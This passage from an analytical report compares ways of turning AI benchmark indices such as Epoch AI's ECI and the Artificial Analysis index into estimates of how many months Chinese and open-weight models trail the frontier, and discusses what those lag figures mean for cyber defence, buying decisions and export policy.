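A developer could build the world's best model for one kind of work and still rank low on a composite. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their domain. The same is true of the other three composites, except where the specialty matches the tests. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, six models each have the top score on at least one test, but only Claude Opus 5.5 has the top overall score.

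Missing scores can also make the estimate itself wrong. The uneven model that scored 39% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI would have an estimated ability of 140 if it had been tested only on WeirdML, and 150 if it had been tested only on ARC-AGI. An even model would get nearly the same estimate whichever test was missing. IRT is convenient because it can compare models that took different tests, but the comparison works best when models differ only in overall level.

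Missing scores are particularly harmful when a developer publishes only its good results, because the index is then calculated from a flattering sample. Epoch AI acknowledges that cherry-picked scores could bias the ECI. To reduce this bias, it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer. It also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model.

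Four scores can still give an unbalanced picture of a new model. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, scaling01 made two estimates of its ECI:

| Basis of the estimate | Estimated ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion from the Artificial Analysis index | 158.3 | 154.5 to 162.0 (80%) |
| First benchmark scores from Epoch AI and Moonshot | 155.5 | 153.9 to 158.2 (90%) |

The first scores included only two agentic tests, along with tests of mathematics and knowledge such as FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was weak. The Artificial Analysis index consisted mostly of agentic tests. The ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance, but it is in the direction Kimi K3's strengths would suggest. scaling01 preferred the lower estimate and noted that it could change as more results came in.

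A weighted average can't be calculated if a test is missing. Artificial Analysis therefore has to run all nine tests on a model, or publish an estimate until it has done so. In early November, a week after the launch of version 5, Raschka found totals for only 15 of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page on the Artificial Analysis site. Each new version thus leaves out part of the score history needed to date a follower's level. Cloutier and colleagues avoid gaps by running most tests themselves, but can cover only some models.

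### Indices for a single domain

One way to handle uneven performance across domains is to use a separate index for each. Epoch AI's indices for mathematics and software engineering reuse benchmarks from its general ECI. The general index has only two cyber benchmarks, so the Cyber ECI adds many others. A model with enough cyber benchmark scores can have a Cyber ECI even if it has too few results for a general one.

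Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on this index, which Epoch AI used to calculate the cyber lag of six to seven months it reported in October. The general index could not have shown that lag. CAISI also fits its formula to cyber tasks separately, so it could match GLM-5.2 to one model overall and to a newer one in cyber.

A domain index uses fewer tests, so its scores are usually less certain. It can also hide differences within the domain. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did better on short hacking tasks than on long simulated attacks, and a single cyber score would average the two. Splitting the domain further would help, but after a few splits the reader would be comparing individual benchmarks again.

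### The case for a single number

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, concedes that describing a model with one number is an oversimplification. It defends the method on practical grounds, since it needs no new tests or human voters and ranks models in a plausible order. Most differences between models seem to lie along one general dimension, so a single ability score predicts most benchmark results reasonably well.

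The paper also checked its ability scores against METR's time horizons. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a set of notes on the paper, chrisg777 reports that the scores explained about 75% of the variation in time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. No single benchmark shared more than 13 models with METR's data, so the comparison is rough. METR's time horizons are now one of the ECI's own benchmarks, so they can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

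Agreement between indices provides further support. scaling01 found that scores on the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI are highly correlated, even though only the first uses hand-set weights. The average error of the fit fell by 37% when scaling01 accounted for the Artificial Analysis scale stopping at 100 while the ECI has no upper limit. But the comparison includes models as old as Claude 2, which makes almost any two indices agree more.

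The strongest argument for a fitted scale is that it remains usable after its tests saturate. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A weighted average of saturated tests stops rising, so the index's owner has to replace the tests and start a new series, as Artificial Analysis did four times between January and October 2026. On a fitted scale, saturated tests still help to rank older models, while harder tests rank the strongest ones. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months.

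Artificial Analysis has accepted this argument for its long-run comparisons. Along with version 5, it launched a Progress Index, which applies IRT to its own test results. *AI Trends* uses the new index to follow countries and open-weight models over time, and uses the weighted average to rank current models.

Even a fitted scale needs some tests that the best models can't yet do. The newsletter writer datamager, who independently applied IRT to Artificial Analysis's data, estimated that only two tests were still harder than the frontier. Datamager suggests always having at least three such tests, replacing any test that will probably saturate within six months, and letting no single test provide more than 40% of the measurement.

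## How one lag figure is read off the evidence

A composite index produces a score, which analysts convert into a lag in months in three ways. They match the follower's score to the date when the leader first reached it, they fit a trend line to each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines, or they calculate a lag on each test and average the results. In July 2026 scaling01 calculated lags for Kimi K3 that ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 months, depending on the index and the method.

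### Matching, trend lines and averages

Matching needs only a few scores and dates, so anyone can check it, but the result depends on when one model came out. Trend lines are steadier but can hide a real change. An average over separate tests needs no index but depends heavily on the choice of tests and the kind of average.

Suppose a follower's lags on four tests are 1, 2, 6 and 12 months. The mean is 5.25 months, and the median, halfway between 2 and 6, is 4. If the analyst drops the first two tests as saturated, the mean rises to 9 months, although neither developer's models have changed.

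Dropping those tests may well be right, but it adds almost four months to the estimated lag, so the analyst should choose a rule for saturated tests before seeing the lags.

Some lags can't be measured exactly. On a fifth test, the follower might score below every tested model from the leader, the oldest of which came out 12 months earlier. The lag is then more than 12 months, so an analyst can't calculate the mean of the five lags but can still calculate the median, which is 6 months however long the fifth lag is. Leaving out the fifth test because it has no exact lag makes the follower look closer than it is.

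### Kimi K3's lag on two indices

Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above Opus 4.8 and three below Fable 5. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before Kimi K3, and Fable 5 came out 37 days before it. Kimi K3's score is a quarter of the way from Opus 4.8's to Fable 5's, so its level corresponds to a date about a quarter of the way from the first release to the second. That date is 46 days before Kimi K3's release, which gives a lag of 1.5 months.

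The ECI gave a much longer lag. scaling01's preliminary score of 155.5 put Kimi K3 just above OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

| Method | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the American model just above | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Interpolation between the two models | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Match with the American model just below | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
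| Distance between trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend lines give nearly twice the interpolated lag because Kimi K3 scored well above earlier Chinese models. scaling01 points out that only later releases can show whether it was an outlier or the start of a faster trend. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in 2027, but never on the ECI.

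The choice of index matters more than the choice of method. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, dated two earlier Chinese models by the first closed model with at least the same score on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. Applying this rule to Epoch AI's scores from 1 September gives much longer lags:

| Model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
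|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |

GLM-5.2 raised the best Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index. It scored seven points higher than V4 Pro, but its lag was 37 days longer because the two Chinese models came out 53 days apart, while the American models that matched their scores had come out only 16 days apart.

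By September Epoch AI had tested Kimi K3 more fully and given it 157.3, almost two points more than the preliminary score. It still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so matching still gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and interpolation gives 4.9 instead of 5.3. Fable 5's score also rose, from about 160 to 162.5, so Kimi K3's higher score doesn't mean that it was closer to the frontier than it had seemed.

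Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind and most likely six. He also noted that it was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than three months earlier. If he is right, the 1.5-month lag from the Artificial Analysis index is too short to be Kimi K3's lag in general ability. The best-supported figure for that is about five months, while the 1.5-month figure applies to mostly agentic work.

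scaling01 also forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after that model's launch. The forecast extends Moonshot's own trend of 13.8 points a year until it reaches 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview. The line gets there on 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from early November to late February.

For Chinese models as a whole, scaling01's forecast was 11 months. The two central forecasts can't both be right, because China matches Mythos Preview as soon as Moonshot does. They differ because they extend different trend lines. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace, each additional point takes almost a month, so the Moonshot forecast could be months off even if the trend holds.

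### Published lags side by side

Other published lags differ in who trails whom, when, on which tests and by which rule.

| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Tests | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | China behind the US | 2023 to December 2025 | ECI | Matching on every day; scores within one point count as equal | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | Matching at every score level; near-ties count as equal | 3 months on average |
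| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | ECI | Matching on every day; near-ties count as equal | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber ECI | Matching | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | One Chinese model behind the US | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five domains | Matching and trend lines | 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models behind closed ones | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | Matching on short tasks and long attacks | 4 to 7 months |

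A lag averaged over days is usually longer than one measured on the day of a release, because the lag grows between releases. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI when it was released. Epoch AI's data from 1 September contain no higher-scoring Chinese model, so China's lag on the index had grown to 5.9 months by then. Epoch AI's seven-month figure for China includes many such waits between releases, while CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 Pro does not.

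Epoch AI's averages of three and four months for open-weight models are the easiest to compare, because they use the same index and nearly the same pairing. But they don't show that the lag has grown, because the earlier average was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI averaged it over score levels instead of days.

AISI's and Epoch AI's cyber figures can also be compared, with some caution. Both describe the best open-weight model of the time and suggest a lag of roughly half a year. But AISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own tasks, while Epoch AI combined many benchmarks for GLM-5.3, so the figures can't show whether the cyber lag changed between June and October.

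Much of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch AI's four for open-weight models in the same spring comes from the choice of model. On the ECI, V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind by strict matching, close to CAISI's figure. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher on that index and was five months behind.

### Eight points but four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models at eight ECI points and four months. At a rate of 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain eight points. Epoch AI also compared the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

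Epoch AI handled uncertainty differently in the two figures. It calculated the gap in points by subtracting the best open-weight score from the best score overall. For the lag in months, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model can therefore "match" a closed model whose estimated score is a few points higher.

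Without this allowance for near-ties, the lag is six months, so the allowance accounts for two of the three missing months. The third probably comes from irregularly timed releases, which advance the frontier in jumps rather than by a steady 14 points a year.

The near-tie rule also favours models with uncertain scores, because wider uncertainty makes it easier for a model to come out ahead in 5% of the recalculations. A new open model with few test results could therefore seem closer to the frontier than a thoroughly tested one with the same score. Six months is the better estimate of the lag in early 2026. The four-month figure means only that the data can't rule out a tie with closed models of that age.

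### Ranges and separate domains

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number, but published ranges describe different things. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. Epoch AI's range for China, 4 to 14 months, shows how much the lag changed over three years. scaling01's range for Kimi K3, 4.4 to 5.3 months, comes from the release dates of two American models and, like the other two, is not a margin of error.

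Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3's score, 154.7 to 159.7, gives a rough estimate of such a margin. The lower end matches GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the upper end matches GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, so the lag on this index alone could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months. This estimate ignores the uncertainty in the American models' scores.

Even a wide range may leave out the most useful information, which is how the lag varies by domain. Kimi K3 led in front-end coding but was at least seven months behind in research mathematics, so "about five months" doesn't describe either. Separate figures for each domain would be more informative, although each would be based on fewer tests.

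A lag figure for one domain helps only if readers can see which domain it describes. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported AISI's lag figure of four to seven months. The article said the figure covered cyber capabilities, but the headline didn't mention this, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

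Even within cyber, one lag figure can summarize very different results. A lag of six to seven months on the Cyber ECI is compatible with no lag in finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests that skill, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires turning flaws into working attacks.

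### Models that developers have not released

Unreleased models affect forecasts more than they affect backward-looking lags. Dating Mythos Preview from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff already had access to it, moves the date when the American frontier passed Kimi K3's level nine days earlier and increases the lag from 4.4 months to 4.7. The forecast time for Moonshot to match Mythos Preview increases much more, from 8.6 months to almost ten. scaling01 cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic launched.

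Followers also test their models before releasing them. If both sides waited equally long, the delays would cancel out. scaling01 suspects that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true lag.

In July scaling01 also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and argued that nobody would have said China was catching up if the companies had released them. If the two models were as strong as scaling01 expected, an earlier release would have widened the gap in points and lengthened the forward-looking lag. It would not have changed Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because American models had already passed its level by March.

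### Choosing a figure for a purpose

#### Cyber defence

For defenders, the most useful lag figure is one for open-weight models on cyber tasks, and the lower end of its range is safer to plan around. A company that prepares for a seven-month lag may be exposed if the lag is only four months, and it would lose little by preparing for four.

The relevant date is when anyone can download the weights, which may be later than the launch. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but promised the weights by 27 July. Z.ai planned to give only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 at first, according to Axios.

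A lag also doesn't show whether a model is already dangerous. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier, but in October Epoch AI reported that it had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

#### Buying decisions

A company choosing a model has little use for a lag in months. It is comparing models on sale now, so it needs their scores on work like its own and their cost per finished task. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

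The savings can be much larger against an older flagship. On cyber tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro, based on advertised prices, which may differ from a buyer's real costs. For a buyer whose tasks both models can do, a saving of that size would matter far more than V4 Pro's five-month lag on AISI's short tasks.

#### Export policy

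Restrictions on exporting a model can delay other countries only until they develop their own. OODA Loop's *Why Blocking AI Models Won't Stop the Cyber Threats They Create* makes this argument about the US government's since-revoked export controls on Mythos and Fable. To judge how much time such controls could gain, policymakers need a forecast of how long China will take to match the United States in the abilities they want to restrict. scaling01's forecasts suggest that China will match Mythos Preview's general ability roughly 9 to 11 months after its launch.

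Policymakers deciding on chip exports need a broad index, because computing power supports nearly every AI ability. Mowshowitz complains that a single impressive benchmark result has repeatedly persuaded people in Washington that America's lead was gone, and that this has substantially affected policy. Some then argue for selling China more chips. But even a reliable estimate of the lag can't show whether chip controls work, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese companies would be without them.

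#### Forecasts of strategic advantage

Forecasters who want to know which country will gain the most from AI need a forward-looking lag with a wide range. Results on long tasks deserve more weight than those on short ones. Mowshowitz considers long tasks more relevant to cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, this weighting would mean using the lag of almost seven months on simulated attacks instead of the four-month lag on short tasks.

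scaling01 notes that a country with more and better chips can run more copies of an equally capable model and run them faster. Two countries could therefore have no measured lag between them even though one gets far more work out of its models.

The amount of progress in a month also changes over time. Mowshowitz observed that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that more now happens in each month. A forecaster comparing lags from different years should therefore also compare how much the leading models improved during each lag.
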